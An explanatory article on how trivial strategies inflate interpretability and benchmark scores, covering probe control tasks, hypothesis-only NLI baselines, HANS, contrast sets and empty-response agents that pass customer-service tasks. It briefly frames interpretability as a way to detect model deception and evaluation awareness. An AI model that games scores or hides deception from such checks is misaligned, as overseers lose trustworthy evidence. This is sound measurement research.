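# Trivial strategies that inflate interpretability scores, and the baselines that expose them

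## What interpretability scores measure and what counts as a trivial strategy

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. An automatic training procedure sets the billions of numbers in a chatbot's language model, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Some interpretability tools search the network's internal state for a concept, some switch off parts of the network, and some use a second model to describe the state in words. Many AI safety researchers hope these tools will one day reveal deception or plans that are not apparent from a model's outputs.

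Researchers can rarely check an interpretability tool against a known account of what happens inside a network, so they judge it by scores, such as how often a prediction is correct, how much of a behaviour survives an intervention, or how closely a reconstruction matches the original. Any of these scores can be high for reasons unrelated to the conclusion drawn from it. A trivial strategy is a rule that earns a high score without carrying the information the interpretability claim is about. A baseline is the score that a deliberately uninformative or simpler alternative reaches, and readers need it to judge whether a score of, say, 92% is impressive.

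### The tools, on one sentence

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" to study GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The natural next word is "Mary". The sentence is a good test case because a short procedure solves it: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

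A language model splits the sentence into tokens, here roughly one per word, and passes them through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small. At each token position, every layer produces a list of numbers called the activation at that layer and position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual design, in which each layer adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, so that later layers can use earlier layers' results. The final activation at the last word, "to", determines a raw score (a logit) for every possible next token. The gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" is a convenient measure of how well the model does the task.

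A probe is a small classifier, often a single linear formula, trained to predict a property from activations. For example, a researcher could collect the activations at "to" from thousands of similar sentences and train a probe to predict who receives the drink. The usual score is the probe's accuracy on sentences outside the training set.

Ablation replaces part of the activations with something uninformative and measures how much the output changes. Zeros are the simplest replacement, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may depend on the activations' usual average. Wang and colleagues therefore substituted averages over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. These averages preserve the information that a name is in a certain position but remove the information about which name it is.

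In activation patching, the replacement comes from another run of the model, such as one where Mary gives the drink and the right answer is "John". A researcher copies one activation from that run into the original run and checks whether the output shifts from "Mary" towards "John". A common score divides this shift by the full gap between the two runs' outputs, so 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it closed the whole gap. Values outside that range can occur.

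A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. For this sentence, Wang and colleagues propose a circuit of attention heads, which move information between token positions. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before, others steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. This is written h ≈ Dz, where h is the activation, D is the dictionary and z is a list of coefficients that are mostly zero. Researchers hope that each dictionary vector matches a concept, perhaps "a name that has already appeared". One standard score is explained variance, which is 0 for always predicting the mean activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

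A verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words. Given the activation over "to", its description might be that the next word will be the name of the person receiving the drink. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes natural language autoencoders, which add a second model that turns the description back into an activation. Researchers can then score the description by how much of the original activation the second model recovers.

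### Two words with several meanings

Two words that recur in this literature, "faithfulness" and "completeness", name different quantities in different corners of it.

In circuit analysis, researchers measure faithfulness by ablating everything outside the circuit and comparing how well the circuit does the task with how well the whole model does it. Wang and colleagues write F(M) for the model's average gap between the right and the wrong name and F(C) for the circuit's, and they want |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. Their completeness criterion is harder to meet, because the circuit and the model must stay similar after the same set of parts K is removed from both, for every possible K within the circuit.

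A toy case shows why faithfulness and completeness are both needed. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, and either one alone produces the answer. A proposed circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful. Removing that sub-circuit from both the proposed circuit and the model leaves the proposed circuit empty, but the model still produces the answer using the other one. This test shows that the proposed circuit was incomplete, which measuring faithfulness alone could not have revealed.

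Even people who study circuits use the same terms differently. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) measures completeness by deleting the entire circuit from the model and testing how well the rest performs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices involved in an ablation, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to cut whole components or single connections, so two "faithfulness" scores can come from different experiments.

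Input attribution scores how much each part of an input mattered for a prediction. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) calls a highlighted passage faithful if it influenced the prediction, and merely plausible if people find it convincing. It measures faithfulness by comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence after deleting the highlighted words, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else, and should be small. A passage can do well on only one of these measures. If a film review contains both "superb" and "delightful", and either word is enough for a classifier to predict "positive", then highlighting "superb" alone does well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness.

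Completeness in input attribution requires the contributions of all input features to add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on a neutral one, such as a black image (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*). If the probability of "Mary" is 0.6 for the full sentence and 0.1 for a blank one, the contributions of the words must total 0.5. Crediting the whole 0.5 to "store" would satisfy the rule just as well as crediting it to the names. Sundararajan and colleagues call the property a sanity check, and it deserves about that much weight. Completeness in circuits has little to do with this property despite the shared name, and is closer to comprehensiveness.

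Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, add that some authors use "completeness" and "fidelity" as synonyms for faithfulness. They also show that accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that faithfulness is a real, common requirement but incompletely specified, and that whoever picks a measure has to justify the choices that requirement leaves open.

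### Four claims a score may support

Researchers can use the same score to support claims of very different strength. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims by the kind of evidence they need, using Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a correlation, intervening, and asking what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Three of the four claims below are based on this scheme.

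**Presence** means that the information is in the activations, and the standard evidence for it is an accurate probe. If a probe recovers "Mary" from the activation at "to", the recipient's identity is decodable there, but it may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer.

A model **uses** information if its output depends on it. Testing this requires an intervention, such as erasing or swapping the information and checking whether the next word changes. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot refusing a harmful request. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations shows that refusal is decodable at that layer. Researchers have to change the activations to show that doing so alters refusal, and the experiment shows this only under the conditions tested.

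Claims about **mechanism** concern how the model produces a behavior, such as claims to have found "the" circuit or "the" refusal direction. A successful intervention is not enough to support them, because another route through the network may produce the behavior equally well. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. If a reversible transformation is applied after the encoder and undone before the decoder, the reconstruction error stays exactly the same, but the supposed concepts change. Requiring sparsity narrows the options, but several sparse dictionaries can still fit about equally well, so a low error does not identify the concepts the model uses.

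**Advantage** means that the tool supplies something a simpler method would not. A method can pass the test for presence and still fail this one. For example, a probe that detects French text from a model's activations may be entirely correct, but reading the text would give the same answer. Barez and colleagues list the lack of such comparisons, for instance against behavioural methods or random activations, among the field's persistent weaknesses.

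People disagree about how much the mechanism claim matters. Supporters of "pragmatic interpretability" would judge tools by success on well-chosen practical tasks and leave open whether anyone has understood the network. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a practice task carries over to the real one only if it rules out other internal explanations that are consistent with success on the practice task but failure on the real one. The objection seems right for any tool meant to work in unfamiliar situations. The pragmatic view also makes the advantage claim more important, because if usefulness is the only standard, a tool that gets the same results with fewer resources is better.

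### Trivial with respect to what

Suppose a verbalizer is given the activation at the word "to" and answers, "Mary and John are at a store and John is giving someone a drink." If the verbalizer had no other access to the sentence, this answer is good evidence that the activation retains a name from eleven words earlier. But it is worthless as evidence of unspoken reasoning, because anyone could have written it from the sentence itself.

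*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls text inversion, the recovery of nearby input text from an activation, the usual objection to methods that read activations in natural language. Such a method would have to add information that reflects the model's internals and goes beyond the input, which *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) calls privileged information. Whether a strategy is trivial therefore depends on the claim being made, so the claim has to be stated before the strategy can be judged.

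Most trivial strategies belong to one of four families. One is copying, described above for verbalizers, which can also produce high scores in other methods without revealing anything about mechanism. An autoencoder with no limit on its coefficients could pass every activation through unchanged and reach an explained variance of 1. Patching the entire last-layer activation at "to" transfers the other run's answer in full, because the model computes the next word from that activation alone.

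A constant rule gives the same answer whatever the input. Suppose a probe has to tell whether a sentence describes someone giving something away, and 90 of 100 test sentences do. A rule that always answers "yes" scores 90%. A probe that scores 92% makes 8 errors instead of 10, so it removes only a fifth of the rule's errors, and with only 100 sentences, a lead of two could easily be luck. If the test were split evenly between the two labels, the constant rule would score 50%, and the same 92% would remove 42 of its 50 errors. Dividing the gain over the baseline by the largest possible gain, as these fractions do, puts scores from different tests on a common scale. Accuracy also doesn't show which kinds of errors the probe makes. On the uneven test, a probe could score 92% by catching two of the ten exceptions with no false alarms, or by catching six and wrongly rejecting four sentences that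 do describe giving.

Surface cues are features of the text, such as vocabulary, length or word order, that happen to correlate with the label. If every test sentence has the form "When Mary and John …, John gave", the rule "answer with the first name" is always right without checking which name is repeated. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from translation. In an imagined data set where all doctors are men and all men are doctors, a neuron that responds to "doctor" and a neuron that responds to "male" behave identically, so no score on that data can distinguish them. Only the "doctor" neuron would show that the model infers gender from profession.

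In the last family of trivial strategies, the tool is powerful enough to work out the answer itself. For example, an early layer's activation might retain all the names in the sentence without yet singling one out. A large enough probe could learn the three-step recipe and output "Mary" on its own. Barez and colleagues distinguish between a property that can be computed from an activation and one that the activation encodes. The probe's success is fair evidence that the activation contains the information needed to find the answer, but it is no evidence that the model has used that information to find it. This concern is stronger for a verbalizer, because it is a whole language model.

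Researchers often build these strategies on purpose, as tests. Examples include the rule that always answers "yes" and the partial-input baseline, a model that receives only part of each example and should not be able to do the task. Training can also produce these strategies unintentionally, because it rewards whatever raises the score. If the input text contains the answers to all of a verbalizer's training questions, training rewards the verbalizer for recovering that text.

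If a trivial strategy can get a high score, a high score alone doesn't show whether a tool relies on that strategy. To find out whether a probe has learned the first-name rule or the recipient, a researcher needs sentences where the two give different answers. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the first-name rule gives "John", but the recipient is "Mary".

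## Dataset artifacts: tests that models passed without doing the task

Trivial strategies were a known problem in tests of language understanding before they were one in interpretability, and similar baselines expose them in both. The best-documented case is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. Each item has a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a hypothesis, such as "There are animals outdoors". The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise.

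Training a neural network on this task takes many labelled pairs. For SNLI, a 2015 dataset of 570,000 pairs, crowd workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Its successor, MultiNLI, added premises from other genres, including fiction and telephone speech.

### Answering from half of the question

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) counted which words went with which label. To write a true sentence, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, so "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" point to entailment. To write a neutral one, they added a reason or an adjective, so "because" and "tall" point to neutral. "Nobody" and "no" point to contradiction, and so does "sleeping", since a sleeping person contradicts almost any activity.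 Even "cat" suggests contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Length is also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral.

None of this makes any single item wrong, and a person checking items one by one would not notice it, but a classifier can detect it. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only words and pairs of neighbouring words, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, without the premise. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always giving the most common label scores 34.3%, which closes about half the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9%, compared with a baseline of 35.4%.

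They then split the SNLI test set into items the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and items it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three full models scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard items by construction, so the full model must have relied on something else there, though that could be another shortcut.

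Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural network that was given only the hypotheses from ten data sets. It scored 69.0% on SNLI. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten data sets, and no better on the other four. To find words that give away the label, they computed the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label, p(l|w) = count(w, l) / count(w). The share for contradiction was 0.88 for "sleeping" and 1.00 for "Nobody".

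On one of the ten sets, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for any model given both sentences. Part of that score comes from ordinary knowledge, since a reader can accept "Experts were sentient" and reject "The campaign was sentient" without seeing a premise. A high hypothesis-only score means that the test poorly measures inference from the premise, but the model may still have learned something real about language.

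Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, list the steps for building such a baseline:

1. Choose which part of each example to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test it on the reduced test set.

A partial-input baseline has to be trained on the partial input, because removing the rest only at test time can miss cues in the dataset. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) describes models trained on full MultiNLI pairs and tested without the premise. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, fell to 35.5%, the same as always guessing the most common label. A classifier trained on the hypotheses alone does much better, so BERT's low score does not show that MultiNLI is free of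 cues. For a verbalizer, the equivalent baseline is trained on the text without the activations.

VQA, a popular data set of questions about photographs, had similar flaws. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that answering "yes" to every question that starts "Do you see a" scores 87% on those questions. People wrote the questions while looking at the pictures, so they tended to ask about things that were there, such as a clock tower.

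To remedy this, they collected balanced pairs of pictures. A worker saw a picture with its question and answer, then chose, from the 24 most similar pictures, one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new picture. A model that is given only the question produces the same answer for both pictures, so it gets at least one wrong.

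The balancing was incomplete because workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions, and for about 9% the new majority answer was the same as the old one. After training on the balanced data, a question-only model scored 43.0%, down from 48.2% on the original set, while always answering "yes" scored 24.0%. The best full model scored 59.1%, down from 60.4%, so its lead over the question-only model grew from 12 points to 16. That lead measures the picture's contribution better than either score alone.

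Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran the same check on tests that ask questions about a passage. They either assigned questions to passages at random or replaced the passage with gibberish that contained the candidate answers. In one part of the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences of a story and supplies the missing verb in the next. A model with no usable story scored 55.7%, while the same design with the story scored 52.5%. Other tests were much harder to pass without both the passage and the question. On SQuAD, where the answer is a stretch of text from the passage, a model given both scored 79.1 on F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer. It scored 14.8 with the passage alone and 4.0 with the question alone.

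### A shortcut that reads both sentences

A hypothesis-only baseline can't detect a shortcut that compares the two sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied three of these:

- The lexical overlap heuristic predicts entailment if every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, in any order.
- The subsequence heuristic requires an unbroken stretch of the premise. It wrongly infers "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced".
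- The constituent heuristic requires a complete grammatical unit. It wrongly infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

The MultiNLI training set contains 2,158 items that support the overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. The heuristic is right 89% of the time when it applies, so training does little to make a model learn anything better.

Listing every combination of cue and concept, each present or absent, shows which items distinguish the two. Here the cue is full word overlap, the concept is implication, and the rule answers "implied" when the cue is present and "not implied" otherwise.

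| All hypothesis words in the premise? | Implied? | Premise → hypothesis | The rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | Implied (right) |
| Yes | No | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | Implied (wrong) |
| No | Yes | Two dogs are running through a field. → There are animals outdoors. | Not implied (wrong) |
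| No | No | Two dogs are running through a field. → The pets are sitting on a couch. | Not implied (right) |

The rule scores 100% on a test with only the first and last kinds of item, 50% on a test with equal numbers of all four, and zero on the two middle kinds alone. An average over all four can hide what a model is doing, so each kind needs its own score. Researchers can check probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in the same way, by crossing prompt format with whether the prompt is actually a test.

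McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS from the first two rows. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it fails. They generated 1,000 items from each template, for a total of 30,000. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it sounded odd.

BERT, then among the best models on this task, scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% where the heuristics gave the right answer. Where they gave the wrong answer, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The mean of the six scores is about 55%, which looks like guessing, but the separate scores show that BERT labeled almost every item "implied". People also found HANS fairly hard, but online workers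 scored 75% on the implied items and 77% on the others, so they were not following the heuristics. Linguists scored 97%.

Judging by its behaviour, BERT probably had the information it needed for the task but did not use it. Earlier work had found that it handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects. Yet it got 0% on items that simply swap the subject and object.

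Adding 30,000 HANS-like items to the training data raised BERT's scores to about 100%, but BERT did less well when McCoy and colleagues withheld some templates from the added data. After training that included passive sentences only where the hypothesis did not follow, it scored 0% on passives where the hypothesis did follow. It had apparently replaced its earlier cue with a new one, treating the passive as a sign that the hypothesis did not follow.

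These results are old and concern small models, but the same training still produces the same failure. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary MultiNLI training scores about 85% on MultiNLI and 10% on the HANS overlap items where the hypothesis does not follow. Training that discounts automatically discovered shortcuts raised the score on those HANS items to 54%, with large differences between runs, and lowered the MultiNLI score by about one point.

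Larger models do much better. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on five inference data sets, including SNLI, MultiNLI and HANS. Most scores were poor without worked examples in the prompt and rose sharply with a few. The largest models stayed below 70% on a set designed to defeat earlier models, and scored substantially higher on the other four. When Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the largest Llama model's MultiNLI answers that had been marked wrong, they found some ambiguity in every item. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so HANS is now mostly useful as a design to copy.

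The cues also appear in data written by language models instead of crowd workers. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) describes a hypothesis-only BERT classifier trained on SNLI. It scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on similar data written by GPT-4, which it was not trained on, so the cues seem to be stronger in GPT-4's data.

### Small edits that change the answer

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that, unlike HANS, doesn't require a guess about which shortcut a model is using. The people who know a data set best list the abilities it should test. They then make small edits to existing test items that change the right answer but leave most of the wording, and so most of the cues, in place. They don't check a model's answers while editing, to avoid tailoring the edits to one model's weaknesses.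 An item's edited versions form its contrast set. For many data sets, one person can produce 1,000 edited items in about a week.

Gardner and colleagues also score consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. Suppose each set has one original and one edited item, with opposite labels. A rule that relies on a cue the edit leaves unchanged gives both items the same answer, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero.

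On film reviews, BERT's score fell from 93.8% on the original items to 84.2% on the edited ones, with a consistency of 77.8%. People found the edited reviews no harder, scoring 94.3% before and 93.9% after. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, a strong model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and its consistency was only 39.0%. A contrast set covers only a few of the possible edits, so it can expose a wrong rule but cannot confirm a right one, as Gardner and colleagues accept.

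### What partial-input baselines leave open

A data set can be trivial even if every partial-input baseline fails on it. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding a code word to each sentence of SNLI items. When the premise contains word A, the label is entailment if the hypothesis contains B, contradiction if it contains F, and neutral if it contains D. The other code words follow the same pattern, so each occurs with all three labels and doesn't predict the label on its own. A model that reads both sentences can get every item right by looking up the pair of code words.

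They found a milder version in real data, the SNLI dataset, where a hypothesis-only BERT scored 70.1%. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised this to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the items it had previously missed. For example, given the noun "camera", it correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because people in captions with cameras tend to be smiling.

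*SEA-NLI* (2026) presents a data set about Southeast Asian culture and tests it by prompting two language models with only the hypothesis. The models scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and the paper concludes that the data are robust against simple artifacts. The result is evidence against cues that those models already knew, but prompting a model is a weaker check than training one on the hypotheses. Neither check would find a cue that involves both the premise and the hypothesis.

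It is also a mistake to assume that a model relies on a cue just because the dataset contains it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) edited the context of items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had answered correctly, so that the correct label changed. For example, one hypothesis says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, and the edited premise puts her in the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would give the same answer as before and be wrong.

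They wrote 600 such items, half from SNLI and half from a related task. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, was trained on the original, flawed data and scored between 75% and 90% on every type of edit except neutral to entailment, where it scored 42%. So it mostly did use the premise. This is compatible with the HANS results, since a model that counts shared words also uses the premise. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers a wider range of tasks and reports that full-input models may still rely on partial-input cues, depending on the task and the data. When a partial-input baseline scores well, an experiment like Srikanth and Rudinger's is therefore still needed to find out whether the full-input model relies on the same cues.

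### Passing with an empty answer

Some newer benchmarks for agents, which are language models that use tools to complete tasks, reward doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined τ-bench, which simulates customer service. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent should recognise this and refuse. An agent that does nothing also passes these tasks, without looking up any rules. The flaw is much smaller in the retail tasks, where *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a run that does nothing passes 5 of 115.

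*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) gives a more extreme case from a project that moves database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. One metric compared the outputs of the old and new code, and gave two empty outputs a perfect similarity of 1.0. Oracle produced no output on 11 of the first 20 units of code. An empty migration beat the real agent on every headline metric published up to that point. The paper proposes rejecting any headline metric f unless f(null agent) + ε ≤ f(reference agent) for some positive margin ε.

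A benchmark can also set its scale so that a null answer scores zero. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) uses uninformative fallback answers as the baseline and scores agents by how much of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score they close, so an agent that delivers nothing gets 0. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing microscope images, runs both an empty folder and the correct answers through its scoring program. The second check catches metrics on which even a perfect submission cannot reach full marks.

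## Probe accuracy from word identity, common labels and vocabulary

Probes can exploit the same kinds of cues that the SNLI models did. Because training updates the probe but not the model, the probe may also learn the task from the training labels instead of finding the answer in the model's activations.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks what anyone should compare it to.

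The simplest baseline is to always give the most common label. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained linear probes on GPT-2 small for five linguistic tasks. The probe for deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing scored 81.2%, against a baseline of 78.3%. The probe for naming the grammatical type of a phrase scored 71.3%, against a baseline of 35.7%. Despite its lower score, the second probe did better relative to its baseline, closing 55% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, compared with 13% for the first.

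### Memorising each word's usual label

Part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, has a stronger trivial strategy. Most words nearly always have the same tag, though a few, such as "love", can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. If a probe can identify a word from its activation, it can memorise each word's usual tag and score well without any information about the word's role in the sentence.

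Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this memorising a probe can do. For part-of-speech tagging, their control task works as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the data.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word, with common tags more likely than rare ones, as in the real data.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. "Love" might become an adverb everywhere.
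4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations, using the random tags.
5. Test it on held-out sentences and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task.

The result is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

English grammar doesn't help predict the random tags. The probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag, so it can only guess the tags of words that weren't in its training data.

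Suppose a test set has 100 words. Eighty are occurrences of words that always have the same tag, and 15 are occurrences of words like "love", for which the usual tag is right 10 times. The other five are new words. A probe that only looks up each word's usual tag gets 90 of the 95 familiar words right. If it calls every new word a noun and is right twice, it scores 92%. On the control task it gets all 95 familiar words right and, say, none of the new ones, so its selectivity is 92 − 95 = −3. A probe that detects grammatical roles in the activations but can hardly tell one word from another could also score 92% on the real task but only 15% on the control task, for a selectivity of 77.

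Hewitt and Liang tested linear and multilayer probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The multilayer probe has a hidden layer of 1,000 units. They also tested an untrained network, which passes ELMo's context-free word vectors through a layer with random weights.

| Activations | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
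| ELMo, first layer | Multilayer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| ELMo, second layer | Multilayer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Untrained network | Multilayer | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |

On the first layer, the hidden units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the multilayer probe still scored 97.2% on the real task, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and is a popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

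The two probes also made different errors. The multilayer probe often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, for plural ones. Hewitt and Liang suspect that this probe detected "plural" and "name" separately and combined them, which the linear probe is less able to do. If so, the distinction between singular and plural names came from the probe rather than from ELMo.

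A linear probe isn't always enough, however. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the multilayer probe scored 92.3% and a simpler one 89.0%. The multilayer probe's selectivity there was −0.7, so its lead might come from information that the simpler probe cannot extract or from better memorising. Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have reached a high score by memorising.

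A multilayer probe on the untrained network scores 97.1%, slightly higher than on ELMo's second layer. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer might seem to have learned nothing about parts of speech, but its selectivity is higher than the untrained network's with either probe. Hewitt and Liang argue that word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, so a probe that does equally well there must depend more on something else. The same reasoning complicates comparisons between ELMo's layers. Probes on the first layer are slightly more accurate but less selective than probes on the second, and their lead in accuracy may only reflect easier access to word identity.

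### Counting the effort a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure of how hard the labels are to learn. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, Alice needs −log₂ p bits to send a label to which the probe gives probability p. She needs one bit if p is 1/2 and three if p is 1/8. Without a probe, she needs about 5.5 bits to send one of 45 equally likely tags.

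Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the cost has to include getting one to him. In the online version, Alice sends a small first block of labels at the full price. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to encode the next, larger block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and blocks ending at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

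L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels and i runs from 1 to S − 1. If a simple rule links activations to labels, the probe finds it early and the later blocks are cheap. Random tags stay expensive for longer because the probe has to learn each word separately. A second version, the variational code, charges directly for describing the probe's weights.

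On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. Despite the similar accuracy, the random tags took more than five times as many bits to encode: 515 kilobits versus 96 with the online code, and 470 versus 85 with the variational code. Sending the tags without any learning would take roughly 5,100 kilobits. Voita and Titov also found that the code lengths were stable across ten probe settings, which removes the need to search for a selective probe.

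Their results for ELMo's input layer, which represents each word without its context, show why this measure needs a baseline too. Accuracy there was higher on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the real tags still had the shorter code (173 kilobits against 302). Unlike random tags, real tags partly follow spelling, since most words ending in "-ly" are adverbs, so a short code can come from regularities in the words themselves. The fall from 173 kilobits at the input layer to 96 at the first layer is better evidence that the first layer makes context available.

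### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that researchers should prefer weak probes. If the aim is to measure how much information the activations R contain about a tag T, the natural quantity is their mutual information, I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag beforehand and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. No probe can have an average cross-entropy loss below H(T|R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest one. On this view, asking whether the activations encode the structure or the probe learned the task is a false dichotomy.

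Pimentel and colleagues put the control on the activations and leave the labels alone. A control function c discards part of each activation, for example everything except which word it belongs to. The gain is the information lost in this way:

gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R))

Across eleven languages, BERT's estimated information about parts of speech was higher than the word-only control's in only five. For the grammatical relation between two words, it was higher in all the languages tested, but by at most 12%. The estimated gain can be negative, though the true gain can't, because it is the difference between two estimates that each come from an imperfect probe. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that words are not very ambiguous in their part of speech, which makes tagging an uninformative test of what context adds.

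Their argument is a problem for all probing because it implies that a perfect probe would do equally well on every layer that keeps sentences distinct, including a layer with random weights. A model computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different activations, no information is lost, and BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does.

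This seems right as mathematics, and it means that saying only that a property is present in a layer tells us almost nothing. Layers differ in how easily a classifier of a given size, trained on a given amount of data, can extract the property. Pimentel and colleagues call for a formal definition of ease of extraction, and description length is one candidate. Their practical disagreement with Hewitt and Liang is smaller than it looks. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) reports, from theory and experiments, that controlling the labels and controlling the activations are equivalent as long as the control is random.

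### When two controls disagree

Li and colleagues found a case where a control task and an untrained network rank probes in opposite orders. Their prompting probe trains 200 input vectors, placed before the sentence, to steer GPT-2 towards outputting the right tag, without a separate classifier. They compared it with ordinary probes on GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights.

| Probe | GPT-2, real tags (%) | GPT-2, control tags (%) | Random copy, real tags (%) | Random copy, control tags (%) |
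|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
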